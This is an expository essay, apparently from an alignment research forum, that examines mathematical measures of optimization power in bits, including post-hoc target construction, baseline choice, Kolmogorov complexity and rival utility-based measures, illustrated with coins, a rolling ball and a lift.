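Dingle and Hutter approach the question from the other end, by asking how complex the best outcome can be. Let $X$ be the set of possible outcomes for a problem of size $n$, and let $f$ be the function to maximize. To print the outcome that comes in place $r$, a program can list all the members of $X$, evaluate $f$ on each, sort them, and print number $r$. So

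$$K(x_r \mid n) \le K(X \mid n) + K(f \mid n) + K(r \mid n) + O(1),$$

where the bar means that the program receives $n$ for free and $O(1)$ is a constant that does not grow with $n$. The set of all strings of a given length is very simple, even though most of its members are not. If $f$ is simple as well, then so is the best outcome. Dingle and Hutter's example is to count the ones in a string of ones and zeros, which is "more heads is better" in another notation, and the best string is all ones.

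For the description charge, this bound has a consequence that may be surprising. Take $n$ fair flips and a string $x$ in place $r$ of some ranking. At least $r$ strings rank as high as $x$, so the score is at most $n - \log_2 r$. By the bound, the ranking costs at least $K(x) - K(r)$ bits, less a constant, and $K(r)$ exceeds $\log_2 r$ by at most about $\log_2 n$. Subtracting the cost from the score gives

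$$\text{net} \le n - K(x) + \log_2 n + O(1).$$

The indicator for $x$ scores $n$, and the charge for describing it is about $K(x)$, so its net score is about $n - K(x)$. No other ranking can do much better, so the post-hoc indicator is still close to optimal after the charge. For ordinary strings, however, $K(x)$ is about $n$, which leaves a net score of about zero. The best net score that any ranking can give $x$ is roughly the number of bits by which $x$ can be compressed, which is defined without reference to rankings.

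This supports Altair's hope that Kolmogorov complexity covers every simple computable criterion at once. It also shows how much information about goals gets lost. Dingle and Hutter note that the *worst* outcome under a simple function is simple too. Twenty tails net 15 bits under "all tails is best", but a machine trying for heads would also produce them if it were wired backwards.

Simple outcomes are also common when nothing is aiming at them. A universal computer running a random program prints $x$ with probability of about $2^{-K(x)}$, and Dingle and Hutter report a similar but weaker tendency in many real systems, such as the folding of RNA molecules. If $2^{-K(x)}$ is the baseline, twenty heads score only about $K(x)$ bits under their own indicator, and subtracting the length of the indicator's description removes all of them. No other ranking does better, apart from a constant. The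 best outcome under a ranking is hardly more complex than the ranking itself, and the target always includes that outcome, so a target with an $n$-bit description never has a probability much less than $2^{-n}$. The 15 net bits for twenty heads are therefore relative to a fair coin, and they would disappear under a baseline that favors simple outcomes this strongly.

### The choice of language

Somebody could write a codebook that gives HTTHHTTHTH HHTTHTTTHT a five-bit codeword and "all heads" a long one. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about computer languages. In a sufficiently perverse language, the shortest program describes any account of a person you choose. A reader of Altair's draft asked whether "non-random" meant compressible by some particular compressor. Altair answered that it referred to Kolmogorov complexity, which leaves only the choice of universal computer open.

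The usual defense of that choice is the invariance theorem. Switching between any two universal computers changes an object's complexity by at most a constant, the same constant for every object, because one computer can run a translator for the other's programs. But the constant can be arbitrarily large, and twenty flips are too few to make it negligible. The tutorial on minimum description length warns that in small samples the chosen hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of syntax, and Dingle and Hutter expect their results to be less clear in real examples with small objects.

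The choice of language seems less worrying if the aim is only to avoid being fooled. The $2^{-c}$ bound holds for any prefix-free codebook, even an odd one, if it was fixed without knowledge of the result. An odd codebook has short codewords wasted on targets that nobody will ever hit, but it does not make false alarms more common. In any codebook, at most one string in 1,024 can have a codeword at least 10 bits shorter than the string itself. The trick works only if the analyst chooses the codebook after the flips, and that moves the post-hoc choice from the ranking to the language.

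A harder problem is that two people with sensible but different codebooks can disagree about *which* goal a system has. Changing the universal computer changes Kosoy's $g$ by at most a constant, but it may change which utility function ranks highest. Kosoy expects this for unagentic policies, since there is no canonical way to assign a utility function to a rock, and hopes the ranking becomes more stable as $g$ grows. A conjecture that would have made the utility function nearly unique in the limit was false as first stated, though Kosoy thinks other versions might be true.

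Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, so no program can take any string and return the length of its shortest description. In practice people use ordinary compression software, or a restricted language like the codebook above. These substitutes can miss a pattern, but they never overstate the net score, because a description someone has found is never shorter than the shortest one and so the charge is never too low. Someone who gets the first thousand binary digits of π from a coin, and doesn't recognize them, will wrongly conclude that nothing unusual happened. But a score of 15 net bits still stands if someone later finds a shorter description, since that would only raise it.

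### Complicated goals

Some optimizers have targets that no short program describes. One of Dingle and Hutter's examples is the assignment problem, which asks how to match *n* people to *n* jobs so that their total suitability, based on a table of ratings for each person in each job, is as high as possible. With ten people there are 3,628,800 possible assignments, so the best one scores at most 21.8 bits. If the ratings run from 1 to 8 and follow no pattern, the table takes 300 bits to write down. Subtracting that length leaves a net score of about −278, and the solution itself looks like a random shuffle. Under this measure, a manager who works out the best assignment shows less optimization than one who assigns people at random and happens to get alphabetical order.

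The proof doesn't require such a large deduction. A codebook can depend on anything except the result. If the table of ratings was on file before the manager started, the codebook can include it, and "make the total rating as high as possible" might then take five bits to encode, leaving nearly 17 bits. An observer who never sees the table can't use it in a codebook, so to them the assignment looks like chance.

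The description should also cover only the target and leave out irrelevant details. Dingle and Hutter consider a system of *n* ones and zeros in which each linked pair earns its own positive amount when both are ones. The list of amounts may be very long, but all ones is the best arrangement whatever the amounts are, so an observer can ignore the list and use the short ranking "all ones is best".

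Human goals are probably the most important of the complicated goals. No one has written a short program that specifies what people want, and a penalty for program length could easily exceed the highest score a single act could earn. A prior based on knowledge of people would penalize human goals much less. Watching the same person for a long time would also help, because the scores from many acts can add up to more than the penalty. Both remedies use information from outside the record, and the indicator construction is most persuasive when there is no such information.

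### A two-headed coin

A two-headed coin isn't trying to do anything, but it scores 15 bits after twenty flips, once we subtract the five bits needed to describe the target. If the description still took five bits, the coin would score 995 after a thousand flips.

Yudkowsky anticipated this case in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He requires that describing a system as an optimizer shorten the message, and also that there be no better description that leaves optimization out. We don't need to say that the coin always wants to come up heads, because "the coin always comes up heads" predicts the same flips. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) turn this comparison into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, by giving a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by giving the function it optimizes, and then use Bayes' rule to find the probability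 of each from the system's behavior. Both descriptions of the two-headed coin predict every flip perfectly, but the agent description also has to say that the coin chooses whatever best serves its goal. If that takes ten bits, the device description comes out ahead by a factor of 1,024, whether after twenty flips or a million.

Penalizing targets that take longer to describe separates patterns from accidents, but separating optimizers from other sources of patterns requires a further comparison. The wiki page *Defining optimization* gives the example of a bottle cap. Water in an open bottle could end up almost anywhere, while a cap keeps it in a small, easily described region, yet few people would call the cap an optimizer.

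Shane Legg, who co-wrote *Agents and Devices*, raised a related objection in a 2008 comment on *Optimization*: a tiny target in a huge space can be trivial to hit, for instance if the space is smooth and slopes toward the best point everywhere. Another commenter noted that one can enlarge such a space at will by adding dimensions, without making the problem harder. A very simple algorithm could then score arbitrarily many bits, and deducting bits for the target's description would barely lower the score, because "go to the lowest point" is a short description.

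Yudkowsky replied that how hard a problem feels is separate from how much optimization goes into solving it. He said that whether to call something an optimization process depends on whether it reaches the same goal on different occasions, under different conditions and from different starting points. A mechanical description has to cover every disturbance, while a goal needs describing only once. If somebody blocks one of a chess program's plans, its next moves change completely, but "it will win" remains a good prediction. A two-headed coin also keeps giving heads however one flips it, but the mechanical description covers all those flips without getting longer. Twenty heads in a row can't distinguish the coin from a machine that would find another way to get heads if someone filed one of the faces flat, because nobody filed a face during those flips.

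## A ball that comes to rest on a track: resolution, time and baseline

Unlike a coin flip, which has two outcomes, most physical systems have no agreed list of outcomes. Anyone who applies the construction to them has to decide how finely to divide the possibilities, whether to include the past, and which possibilities are equally likely. The score can be anything from zero to infinity depending on these decisions.

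A track covers one metre of ground and curves upward to the right like one side of a shallow bowl. Its height grows with the square of the distance from the low end, reaching 1 millimetre at 10 centimetres, 25 millimetres at 50 centimetres and 100 millimetres at the right end. A ball released on the track rolls down to the left, slowed by a felt lining, and comes to rest 10 centimetres from the low end. For now the baseline is uniform, so equal lengths of ground are equally likely to contain the resting place.

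### Smaller and smaller cells

If an observer records the resting place to the millimetre, there are 1,000 cells, and the indicator of the ball's cell scores log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Recording to the micrometre gives a million cells and a score of about 20 bits. Every tenfold improvement in resolution adds about 3.3 bits, even though the ball rests in the same place. If outcomes are exact points, each has probability zero and the indicator's score is infinite, as Altair notes in a footnote to *Draft*.

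In general, let $f(x)$ be the baseline's probability density at the resting place, per metre, and let $\varepsilon$ be the width of a cell in metres. If the cells are small, the indicator scores

$$-\log_2\bigl(f(x)\,\varepsilon\bigr) = \log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - \log_2 f(x).$$

The first term depends only on the instrument and grows without limit as the cells shrink. If there were a smallest possible length, the term would stay finite but be no more informative. With cells the size of the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, every resting place on the track would score about 116 bits.

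If the resting places are ranked by height, with lower being better, the score is the same at every resolution. The target is everything from the low end up to the ball, which is a tenth of the track. That is 100 cells out of 1,000, 100,000 out of a million, or an interval of length 0.1 if the track isn't divided into cells, and the score is 3.3 bits in each case. Finer cells multiply the number of cells in the target and in the track by the same factor. Under the indicator, the target stays at one cell while the track gains cells, so the score rises.

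The height ranking gives an infinite score only to a ball at exactly the lowest point. This has probability zero under the baseline, which agrees with the guarantee that a ranking fixed in advance seldom gives high scores by chance. But a real track could easily produce this outcome. Suppose a block at the low end stops every ball that gets that far at the same point. Each of those balls scores infinitely many bits by height, because the baseline gives probability zero to an outcome that is common on this track. If a quarter of all balls reach the block, a baseline that includes this fact gives them 2 bits each.

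The score can also grow forever while staying finite at every moment. If the ball halved its distance to the low end every second, its score by height would rise by one bit per second. In a companion post, *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Altair proposes reserving the term "optimization power" for bits per unit time, by analogy with power in physics. By that definition, the ball would have a constant optimization power of one bit per second, at least until friction stopped it.

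The size of the whole space matters as much as the size of the cells. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of searching for a program that compresses the human genome. The search is probably the same whether the space contains all programs under one gigabyte or all programs under ten. But if every program counts equally, the larger space adds about 72 billion bits to the score of whatever program the search finds. The commenter added that search spaces often have no upper limit. In that case a uniform baseline doesn't exist, because infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to one.

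### A hundred moments instead of one

The construction usually concerns whole histories, and there is good reason to use them for the ball too. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (2022), a progress report on a summer project, treats "how likely is this point?" as an imprecise way of asking how likely the system is to pass through the point during some period. Answering that requires probabilities for trajectories, which then determine the probability of the point.

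Suppose the observer notes the ball's millimetre cell at 100 moments. The history is a sequence of 100 cells, and the score of its indicator depends on what the baseline allows:

| Baseline | 100 moments | 1,000 moments |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence of cells is equally likely | 997 bits | 9,966 bits |
| Unknown start, then one cell left, one cell right or no move, equally likely | 167 bits | 1,593 bits |
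| Deterministic law, unknown start | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Deterministic law, known start | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The first row is 100 × log₂ 1,000. The second is log₂ 1,000 for the start plus log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, for each of the 99 moves (ignoring the ends of the track, where fewer moves are possible). In the third row, each cell leads to exactly one next cell, so there are only 1,000 possible histories, one for each start, however long the observer watches. In the last row, only one history is possible, so it has probability one.

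The first two rows differ by 830 bits, entirely because the ball doesn't jump around. In most sequences of cells, the ball jumps from one end of the track to near the other from one moment to the next. The 2022 progress report has the same problem, since its simplest space of trajectories includes discontinuous ones, most of them completely implausible for a real system. The remedy is either to remove them or to let the probability measure rule them out.

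A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* jokingly illustrated this problem with a list of outcomes containing "the laws of physics continue unbroken" and a huge number of ways of breaking them. By that list, anything that leaves the laws of physics alone has hit a tiny target and must be superb at optimization. The commenter concluded that a measure of optimization always needs a prior over what would have happened otherwise, and that people who try to do without one will end up using one while pretending it is objective. For example, counting sequences, as in the first row of the table, looks neutral but implicitly assumes that the ball can teleport.

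Even in the second row, the ball gets many of its bits for lying still. If it stops after 60 moments, the 40 it then spends at rest contribute about 63 of its 167 bits, and any motionless object, such as a rock, would gain bits at the same rate.

The score also depends on whether the outcome is the whole history or only the resting place. Suppose somebody polishes the track so that a ball released from any cell ends up in the lowest one. Under a baseline that includes this law and leaves the start unknown, the history still scores 10 bits, because it includes the ball's starting cell. The resting place scores zero under any ranking, since a score can't exceed $-\log_2 P(x)$ and $P(x)$ is one. Under the uniform baseline, the same resting place scores 10 bits.

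Altair defines counterfactual optimization for systems like the polished track, which move up an ordering by default. It is the change in score between the first state and the last, minus the average change over many starting states. With 1,000 cells ranked by height and a uniform baseline, a ball released on the polished track gains 8.5 bits on average. A ball released at the top gains about 10 bits, so its counterfactual optimization is about 1.4 bits. A ball placed in the lowest cell gains nothing, so its counterfactual optimization is −8.5 bits. These figures reflect only how far each ball had to fall, which seems right because the track affects every ball the same way.

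### Uniform in what?

"Uniform" has meant that equal lengths of ground are equally likely. But a physicist might describe the ball by its height instead, because height determines its potential energy, and might take equal ranges of height to be equally likely. On this track, height is proportional to the square of position, so the new baseline is uniform in $x^2$. The millimetre cell at 10 centimetres now has probability

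$$0.101^2 - 0.100^2 = 0.000201,$$

and its indicator scores 12.3 bits where it used to score 10. The last cell at the right end, where the track is steepest, drops to 9.0 bits.

The ranking by height has the same problem. A ball at 10 centimetres is 1 millimetre high out of a possible 100, so a baseline uniform in height gives the target probability 1/100 and doubles the score from 3.3 bits to 6.6. If the baseline is uniform in the $k$-th power of position, the target has probability $10^{-k}$ and the score is $3.3k$ bits. An analyst who honestly picked a ranking before the ball moved can still reach any score by choosing the baseline's variable afterwards. The guarantee for advance rankings doesn't help here, because it only covers results that actually follow the baseline.

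Once the baseline is fixed, changing the variable doesn't change any target's probability. If equal lengths of ground are equally likely, for example, a physicist can translate that into a non-uniform distribution over heights. The problem arises when the baseline is specified only as "uniform", because that describes a different distribution for each variable. Coin flips avoid this problem because there are finitely many strings, and relabelling them doesn't change their number.

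A reader of the 2022 progress report suggested using the entropy of the probability distribution to capture how narrow a target is. The reply was that this requires the same choice in another form. For continuous variables, the most natural generalization of entropy is the average of $-\log_2 f(x)$, the second term in the formula for cells. It depends on the coordinates and can be negative. For the baseline that is uniform in $x^2$, it is about −0.28 bits if position is in metres. Relative entropy avoids both defects but requires choosing an underlying measure to compare with. More generally, the report notes that an arbitrary system has no canonical notion of size, so "a small target" is incomplete until someone supplies one.

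### An observer who knows everything

The last row of the table gives the ball zero bits because the observer's baseline already includes everything that determined the result. Garrett Baker raised this as an objection in a May 2023 comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. He argued that if optimization is a kind of improbability, then the more someone knows about how an agent works, the less optimized its results are. By the same reasoning, someone who writes an optimization algorithm and so knows where it will end up would not have written an optimization algorithm.

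Altair replied that Baker had the wrong probability in mind. The score measures how surprising a result would be to someone who believed no optimizer was present, whether or not anyone believes this. Once an observer takes the optimizer into account, its success stops being surprising, but this is a change in the observer.

Baker was not satisfied with defining optimization through a prior, because nothing would then be an optimizer to someone who knew everything. Baker compared this to defining an atom as whatever makes the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predict the world well, which would be a poor basis for an atomic theory. Altair then separated the definition of optimization from its measure. Optimization happens when a system's state moves up an ordering, and bits measure how much occurred. Similarly, objects have lengths, but an object is not defined as "a thing that has length".

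This answers the complaint about definitions. But every change of state moves the system up *some* ordering, so the definition again allows the construction unless something else restricts the orderings. It also doesn't settle what score a perfectly informed observer should report.

Another reply in the thread is more useful on that point. Suppose somebody builds a robot to tidy a room and thinks the room would have only a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without it. The robot tidies the room and scores 11 bits. Those bits come from the comparison with a room without a robot, not from uncertainty about the robot, whose success may have been certain in advance. The more confident the builder is that the room would stay untidy without the robot, the higher the score.

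So Baker seems to be wrong that complete knowledge reduces every score to zero. But something odd does happen to the measure in a deterministic world. An observer who knows everything also knows how the room would have turned out without the robot. If it would have been untidy, the baseline probability of a tidy room is zero and the robot's score is infinite. If it would have been tidy anyway, the score is zero. No other values are possible. (The commenter ruled out probabilities of exactly zero, as Bayesians usually do, but an observer who really knows everything has no use for any other kind except one.)

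Intermediate values return if the baseline covers many starting conditions. When a participant objected that a fully informed observer has no counterfactuals left to consider, the robot's defender offered to drop them and run a controlled experiment, recording what happens to a messy room with the robot and then to the same mess without it. If one repeated this with a large collection of messes and one in 2,048 of the rooms without a robot ended up tidy, the score would again be 11 bits. That score would depend on which messes were in the collection, but not on anyone's ignorance.

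This experiment is harder to run on the ball because there is no obvious part to leave out. Without the felt, and with a block to catch it, the ball would have rolled all the way to the low end. It would then have been certain to reach the target defined by height, so the score is zero. On a flat track, the ball would have stayed wherever somebody put it, and if every starting place is equally likely, that baseline gives 3.3 bits. Both are reasonable answers to what would have happened "otherwise".

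Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, sees a similar difficulty even where there plainly is an agent. In an example from Yudkowsky, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but can predict that they will arrive. A natural baseline is that the friend turns at random at each intersection. But the visitor doesn't believe this, and expects to reach the airport whichever way the car turns. To construct the baseline, the visitor has to forget that the friend is an agent while keeping every other belief. Demski suspects that a general procedure for doing this would need some way of detecting agents, so the measure is better for checking an agent one has already located than for finding one.

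That is a serious limitation here, since the construction is supposed to cast doubt on whether an agent is present at all. The 2022 progress report makes much the same point: once an observer believes in the optimizer, its target is no longer improbable, and the researchers had no principled way to define the counterfactual without the optimizer. They thought this would be easier when the observer is unsure whether an optimizer is present, because the observer already has probabilities for the case without one.

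One participant in the 2023 thread went further and called the choice of default distribution essentially the entire problem. We can say that getting a taco takes more optimization in a desert than in Berkeley only if we already know that tacos are less likely to turn up in deserts, which is close to what the measure was meant to reveal. The participant also disliked making a quantity in the world depend on probabilities in somebody's head. Altair hoped to avoid this by using Kolmogorov complexity, which is lower for an ice cube than for the same amount of liquid water, regardless of the observer. A system would then objectively be optimizing if the complexity of its state was falling. Altair was still working through the mathematics.

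### Waste heat

The uniform baseline over exact points makes the indicator's score infinite. An argument in *Measuring Optimization Power* suggests that nothing could earn such a score on purpose. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world is saved (1) or destroyed (0). Nobody knows how it is set. An operation can force it to 1, but the second law of thermodynamics requires one bit of entropy to go somewhere else, for instance into a single photon of waste heat that flies off into space. Anyone who cares about the world and not about the photon would gain from this exchange.

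Before the operation, the state is equally likely to be "0, no photon" or "1, no photon". The operation turns the first into "1, photon" and leaves the second as it is. Physical laws at the finest level are reversible, so two different starting states can't lead to the same final state, and the photon preserves the difference between them. The operation raises the chance of success from one half to certainty for someone who wants the switch at 1, but the chance stays at one half for someone who wants exactly "1, no photon".

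No cleverer operation would help the second person. Let $S$ be the set of possible starting states, all equally likely, and let $T$ be the set of final states that would count as success, both described down to the last particle. Each member of $T$ comes from at most one member of $S$, so

$$P(\text{success}) \le \frac{|T|}{|S|}.$$

"The switch is at 1" covers two final states, enough for both starting states. An indicator on one exact microstate (a complete microscopic description) has $|T| = 1$, so no machine can reach it with probability above $1/|S|$. For everyday objects, $S$ is enormous. A gram of water at room temperature has an entropy of about 4 × 10²³ bits, so it has roughly $2^{4 \times 10^{23}}$ possible microstates.

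This also explains why 1,000 starting cells on the polished track led to a single resting place. The law looked irreversible only because the cells leave out the heat. The 10 bits of information about where the ball began remain in the motions of molecules in the track and the air. An indicator on the lowest millimetre cell doesn't depend on those motions, and the track always satisfies it. Nothing could reliably satisfy an indicator on the exact state of the ball, the track and the air, yet after the fact that indicator gives a far higher score than the one on the cell.

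In Yudkowsky's version of the conclusion, people can optimize because their preferences concern only a few variables, and everything else can absorb the entropy. Optimization would be futile with "maxentropy preferences", which are maximally disordered and leave nowhere for the entropy to go. The inequality by itself proves somewhat less. If someone ranked all microstates in a random order, the top half would have plenty of room for every possible start, so the inequality would not forbid a machine from steering into it. But the machine would have to control the path of every photon and molecule, since a change in any one of them could send the state from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The inequality also assumes that the start is unknown. If only one start is possible, $|S|$ is one and the inequality rules nothing out.

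A commenter asked whether another mind, noticing only the photon, might see the same operation as "photon maximiser accidentally hits switch". Both readings fit a single run in which a photon appears. Over many runs we can tell the two apart, because the switch always ends at 1 but the photon appears only half the time. We would expect a machine for making photons to emit one even when the switch was already at 1.

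## One outcome in eight: the construction under rival measures

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of outcomes. Altair (2012), in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, gives an example of why this may not be enough. Suppose two optimizers reach equally good results, and the same share of possible outcomes would have been better in each case, but the outcomes the second missed were far better than those the first missed. The two get the same score, although the first looks more impressive. Several people have since looked for measures that also use the sizes of utilities, and it would be convenient if one of them gave the construction a low score.

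Suppose a visitor to an eight-floor building steps into a lift, presses a button and arrives at floor 5. In the baseline, all eight floors are equally likely, and pressing the button makes floor 5 certain. The utility function is the indicator of floor 5, so expected utility rises from 1/8 to 1. Yudkowsky's measure gives 3 bits.

### A share of utility instead of a share of probability

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried replacing the target's share of baseline probability with its share of baseline utility, counted from the worst outcome upward. If $u_w$ is the utility of the worst outcome, the score is

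$$-\log_2 \frac{\sum_{y \in T} p(y)\,(u(y) - u_w)}{\sum_{y \in X} p(y)\,(u(y) - u_w)}.$$

For the lift, the numerator is 1/8 × 1. The denominator is also 1/8, because the other seven floors contribute nothing. All the baseline utility lies on the target, so the score is −log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

Every other floor also scores 0, so this measure does not detect the trick. If the lift had stopped at floor 2, the target would have been the whole building. Under an indicator, the formula therefore gives success and failure the same score. A chess player who really cares only about winning would get 0 bits for every game, won or lost.

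A different contrived utility function also restores most of the score. It assigns a utility of 1.01 to floor 5, 1 to each of six other floors, and 0 to the remaining floor. Floor 5 then accounts for 1.01/7.01 of the baseline utility and scores 2.8 bits.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel rejected the formula for another reason, its sensitivity to the worst outcome. They wrote that adding an imaginary outcome with zero probability and a hugely negative utility could make the score arbitrarily low. Such an outcome does change the score, but it seems to raise it instead. Adding a ninth floor that nobody can reach, with utility $-M$, makes floor 5's share $(1+M)/(1+8M)$. The score is 0 bits when $M$ is 0, 2.2 when it is 1, and close to 3 when it is 100. Once the worst outcome is bad enough, all the real floors are about equally far above it, so the weights nearly cancel and the score approaches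 the one Yudkowsky's measure gives.

### Savings in code length

Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, describes optimization as shortening the world's description in a fixed code. If the code has short words for worlds with a house and long words for worlds with a pile of lumber, building the house shortens the description.

Any utility function over finitely many outcomes yields such a code. Each outcome $x$ gets a probability $q(x)$ proportional to $2^{u(x)}$ and a codeword of $-\log_2 q(x)$ bits. For the lift, floor 5 has weight 2 and the others have weight 1, so $q$ is 2/9 for floor 5 and 1/9 for each of the rest. Floor 5 therefore takes 2.17 bits and any other floor takes 3.17. The average under the baseline is 3.04 bits, so pressing the button saves 7/8 of a bit.

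That equals the gain in expected utility, from 1/8 to 1, because each codeword's length is a constant minus the outcome's utility. Multiplying the utility function by ten leaves the visitor's preferences unchanged, but floor 5 then takes about 0.01 bits, every other floor takes 10.01, and the saving rises to 8.75 bits. The saving grows with the multiplier, so anyone who chooses the utility function afterwards can report as many bits as they like. Wentworth notes that the multiplier can be chosen freely, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel conclude that the code is not a useful way to measure optimization in bits.

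A commenter called localdeity made a different complaint, that satisfying someone's preferences can hardly seem like compression. If the world has 100 bits of state and somebody dislikes a random quarter of the possible states, satisfying this person narrows the world down only from 100 bits to 99.58. Wentworth called this a feature, since a person with such a large target is easy to satisfy. But the 0.42-bit difference is Yudkowsky's score for a target with three quarters of the probability. The code-length saving, with utility 1 for liked states and 0 for the others, is a quarter of a bit, or 2.5 bits after multiplying by ten. Wentworth's defense therefore fits a measure of target size better than it fits code length.

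localdeity's next example causes trouble for both. A wall has ten rows of ten cubbyholes, and there are ten heavy rocks. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row and another wants them in the top row. Each wants one arrangement out of about 17 trillion, or 44 bits, but the top row takes much more lifting. Wentworth replied that the energy could have served other purposes, so a full account would include the rest of the world. That's a reasonable answer about cost, but it doesn't stop the construction.

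### Proportional gains

Altair's 2012 post proposes a measure for expected utility that changes over time. It begins from two criteria: the sign of the measure should match the direction in which expected utility is moving, and constant optimization should make expected utility grow exponentially. Dividing the rate of change by the absolute value of expected utility meets both. For a single step from a baseline to a result, the analogue is

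$$\frac{E_{\text{result}}(u) - E_{\text{baseline}}(u)}{|E_{\text{baseline}}(u)|}.$$

The lift is (7/8)/(1/8) = 7. With $N$ equally likely outcomes, the construction's lift is $N-1$, so for the thirty fair coin flips it would be more than a billion.

Changing the units of utility doesn't affect the score, but moving the zero point does. If every floor gains one unit of utility, the score drops from 7 to 0.78. If every floor loses 0.12 units, the baseline's expected utility is only 0.005 and the score rises to 175. Altair was uneasy about this singularity at zero, and about the absolute value, which felt ad hoc. The post suggests that utility might have a natural zero, the point at which an optimizer has no resources left and can't do anything. A commenter objected, rightly it seems, that this confuses how good the world is now with the means of improving it later.

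Another suggestion in the comments was to divide by the standard deviation of expected utility across the agent's options. With eight buttons, one for each floor, the standard deviation is about 0.33. The lift then scores √7, or about 2.65, whatever units and zero point are used for utility.

### The least disturbance

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel returned to the subject in *Optimisation Measures* (2023), which includes a proposal by Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on agent foundations. Garrabrant starts with a measure of disturbance that ignores goals. He then defines the amount of optimization as the smallest disturbance to the baseline that would have given a result at least as good as the actual one, so any disturbance beyond that minimum does not count.

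The post measures disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

which is the number of extra bits per outcome that somebody uses, on average, when outcomes follow $P$ but the code is designed for $Q$. The order of $P$ and $Q$ matters. (It is easy to get wrong, too. A reviewer of Wentworth's post, Leon Lang, pointed out that one of its formulas has them reversed.) For a baseline $p$ and a result with distribution $p_a$, Garrabrant's score appears in print as

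$$\min_{p' \succeq p_a} D(p \,\|\, p'),$$

where $p'$ ranges over all distributions with at least as much expected utility as $p_a$.

For the lift, the only such distribution gives floor 5 a probability of 1. The baseline gives each of the other seven floors a probability of 1/8, and $p'$ gives them zero, so the sum contains 1/8 × log₂((1/8)/0) seven times and the score is infinite. With the arguments swapped, only floor 5 contributes, and the score is 1 × log₂(1/(1/8)) = 3 bits.

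The printed order looks intentional, because a proof in the post's appendix also uses it. It also behaves better when the baseline rules out the good outcome. If the lift would never have gone to floor 5 and the other seven floors were equally likely, reaching floor 5 half the time scores 1 bit in the printed order. In the swapped order, any chance of reaching floor 5 scores infinity, so reaching it half the time scores the same as reaching it every time.

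Certainty is the case that the printed order handles badly. Suppose the baseline is even again, the lift is unreliable, and when it misses floor 5 it goes to one of the other seven at random. The two orders then give these scores:

| Chance of floor 5 | Printed order | Swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.46 bits | 0.60 bits |
| 90% | 2.38 bits | 2.25 bits |
| 99% | 5.27 bits | 2.89 bits |
| 99.9% | 8.18 bits | 2.99 bits |
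| 100% | infinite | 3 bits |

In the first row, the printed order gives 1/8 × log₂((1/8)/(1/2)) + 7/8 × log₂((1/8)/(1/14)) = −0.25 + 0.71 = 0.46 bits. In later rows, each additional nine of reliability (from 0.99 to 0.999, for example) adds about 2.9 bits, so the total grows without limit.

To keep the scores for certain success and certain failure both finite, we must swap the arguments in the formula for gains but not in the one for losses. For results worse than the baseline, the post's formula subtracts the smallest disturbance that would get back to a result as good as the baseline, which is the minimum of $D(p_a \,\|\, p')$ over distributions $p'$ at least as good as $p$. A lift that always goes to floor 2 scores −0.19 bits by this formula, but it would score minus infinity if we swapped the arguments here too.

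An indicator gives the highest possible score in either order. In the swapped order, certain arrival at floor 5 can score at most 3 bits under any utility function, because the actual result is always one of the candidates for $p'$. Under the indicator of floor 5, it is the only candidate, so the score is the full 3 bits.

The next table adds the half-the-time case for the other measures. Its last column shows the highest score that certain arrival at floor 5 could get if someone could choose any utility function afterwards.

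| Measure | Certain arrival, indicator | Arrival half the time, indicator | Certain arrival, any utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Share of utility | 0 | 0 | just under 2.81 |
| Code-length saving | 0.875 | 0.375 | no limit |
| Proportional gain | 7 | 3 | no limit |
| Gain in standard deviations | 2.65 | 1.13 | 2.65 |
| Least disturbance, printed order | infinite | 0.46 | infinite |
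| Least disturbance, swapped order | 3 | 0.60 | 3 |

So the problem isn't unique to Yudkowsky's measure. In four of the seven rows the indicator achieves the maximum, and in the other three a different post-hoc choice scores higher.

### Six conditions and an impossibility

*Optimisation Measures* also approaches the problem from the other direction, by listing what a good measure should satisfy and asking whether anything does. There are six formal conditions:

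1. The score varies continuously with the baseline, the result and the utility function.
2. Multiplying the utility function by a positive number doesn't change the score.
3. Adding a constant to the utility function doesn't change it either.
4. If expected utility is the same as under the baseline, the score is zero.
5. Of two results, the one with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. The score of a mixture of two results is the corresponding average of their scores.

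A seventh, informal condition is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". In particular, it shouldn't just be expected utility under another name.

The post's theorem is that a measure meets the first six conditions if and only if it is the expected value of a standardized version of the utility function. The standardized version must express the same preferences, have an expected value of zero under the baseline, and vary continuously with the utility function and the baseline. The score is therefore the gain in expected utility over the baseline, divided by some scale factor, which is close to what the seventh condition was meant to exclude. The theorem doesn't quite prove the post's claim that the conditions can't all hold at once, because a clever scale factor might still turn out to be interesting. The authors call the theorem moderately strong evidence.

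Read literally, the conditions contradict each other sooner than that. If we keep halving any utility function, condition 2 keeps its score the same while the function approaches zero everywhere. By condition 1, the zero function must then have the same score. But the zero function's expected utility is the same whatever happens, so its score is zero by condition 4. Every score is therefore zero, which contradicts condition 5. The obvious repair, presumably the intended one, is to exclude utility functions that value all outcomes equally.

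After that repair, the six conditions are easy to meet. One measure that meets them divides the gain in expected utility by the gap between the best and worst utilities, and it gives the lift a score of 7/8.

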